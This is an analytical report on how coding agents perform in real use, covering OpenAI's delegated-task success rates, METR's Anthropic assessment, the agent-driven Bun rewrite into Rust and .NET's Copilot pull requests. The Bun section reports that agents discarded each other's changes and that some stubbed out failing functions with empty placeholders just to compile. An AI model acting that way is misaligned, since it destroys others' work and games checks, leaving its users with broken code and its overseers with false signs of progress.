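OpenAI can observe far more everyday agent use than METR can. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, reports on how its researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks judged to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

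The rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI did not use hidden tests to grade this work. In an earlier *Research acceleration* report on 6 September, it described a method in which an AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded, and the published rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving these out could greatly distort the success rate. If 100 tasks produced 28 successes, 32 failures and 40 uncertain outcomes, the reported rate would be 47%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so this problem may be smaller now.

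The agents' tasks also varied, because researchers chose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed since March. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers raised monitoring from 10% to 39% of the tasks they delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The company benefits when researchers learn which jobs to delegate, but benchmarks don't measure that kind of progress.

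The 46% understates the agents' usefulness in one respect, because it excludes tasks that an agent finished after a person intervened. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI sells the agents it describes, so it has an interest in reporting a steep upward trend. But it also published the 25% figure, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers interviewed for the report complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer mostly shows enthusiasm.

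Outside assessors can check such claims only as far as a company lets them. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but the assessment was not a controlled experiment.

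### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that the work took 11 days and that the AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

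Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The first complete draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, but none of it ran. Most of the remaining time was spent fixing about 16,000 compiler errors (faults that stop a program from being built) and then resolving test failures.

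The existing tests made this possible. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one platform they made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

Sumner's supervision also mattered. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. Early on, agents ran commands that shelved or discarded one another's changes. Later, when told to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Each time, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. An unsupervised run might have wasted days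 on such mistakes.

Even this very large set of tests missed some errors, which in benchmark terms are false acceptances. By July, developers had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. One involved a check that contained a step the program needed. The Zig version always ran the check, but Rust leaves the translated check out of finished releases, so a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes broke. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

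Sumner merged the code at the end of the 11 days, but the new version was not yet ready for every user. Eight weeks later, Bun still offered it only as a preview, although Anthropic had been using it in Claude Code since June.

The project is a single case, so it shows that such a rewrite is possible but not how often one succeeds. Sumner began with a week-long trial and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, there would probably have been no article. The estimate of the time saved is Sumner's own, and Anthropic sells the tool that did the work.

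### How much checking people still do

Ordinary development involves many smaller changes, and people still decide which ones to accept. Over ten months, the team behind Microsoft's .NET, a platform for building software, received 878 pull requests from Copilot's coding agent in its main repository. Microsoft says the team merged 535 of them (61%), and that these added an average of about 180 lines each. Some of the other 343 may still have been open, but many must have taken up reviewers' time without producing a usable change.

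The 61% isn't directly comparable to METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The .NET developers chose which tasks to give the agent and could ask for corrections before merging, whereas METR's agents had one attempt.

Agents now produce more work for each person to check. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. At OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking agents would have 84 minutes for each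 eight hours of agent activity. Much of that activity may be waiting for programs to finish, but researchers can't follow every step.

How much work this creates for reviewers is still poorly measured. METR's survey asked people how they review AI work, but METR has not analysed the answers. In the 2025 trial, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That figure is now as dated as the trial's finding that AI slowed developers down, and it leaves out the time colleagues spent reviewing the finished pull requests.

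### Which benchmark results this evidence supports

The Bun rewrite supports MirrorCode's finding that agents can reproduce a large program when they can check their work against the original. Bun was far larger than gotree, but the agents could read its source code and an expert supervised them, so the rewrite is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone.

METR's estimate of 26 minutes of fixing supports FrontierCode's premise that code can pass its tests and still not be ready to merge. The estimate dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how large this problem is for current models, but the complaints about "AI slop" at OpenAI suggest that it persists.

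OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25% are further evidence, along with the results from the Coding Agent Index and GDPx, that one average can hide large differences between kinds of work.

Longer tasks are also harder in practice, though less so than they would be if success on each part were independent. If a six-hour task were like two independent three-hour tasks, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reported 35%. This may be because researchers choose long tasks more carefully, or because an agent that understands a project well enough to finish the first half is likely to finish the second.

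The best agent in SWE-CoWork completed 8 of 101 assignments, and nothing in this evidence closely matches that result. OpenAI's researchers usually already know what they want and can split a project into parts that suit an agent, whereas SWE-CoWork's agents have to collect the requirements and deliver everything at once. Both results could therefore be accurate, and a company's experience will depend partly on how much its staff define and divide the work before giving it to an agent.

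The field evidence doesn't support reading a benchmark score as a share of working time saved. In July 2025 a very simple harness reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified, just after METR's trial found that developers took 19% longer with AI, though the two used different models. The field evidence also doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 is better than GPT-6 Astra, because none of these studies compared them on the same work.
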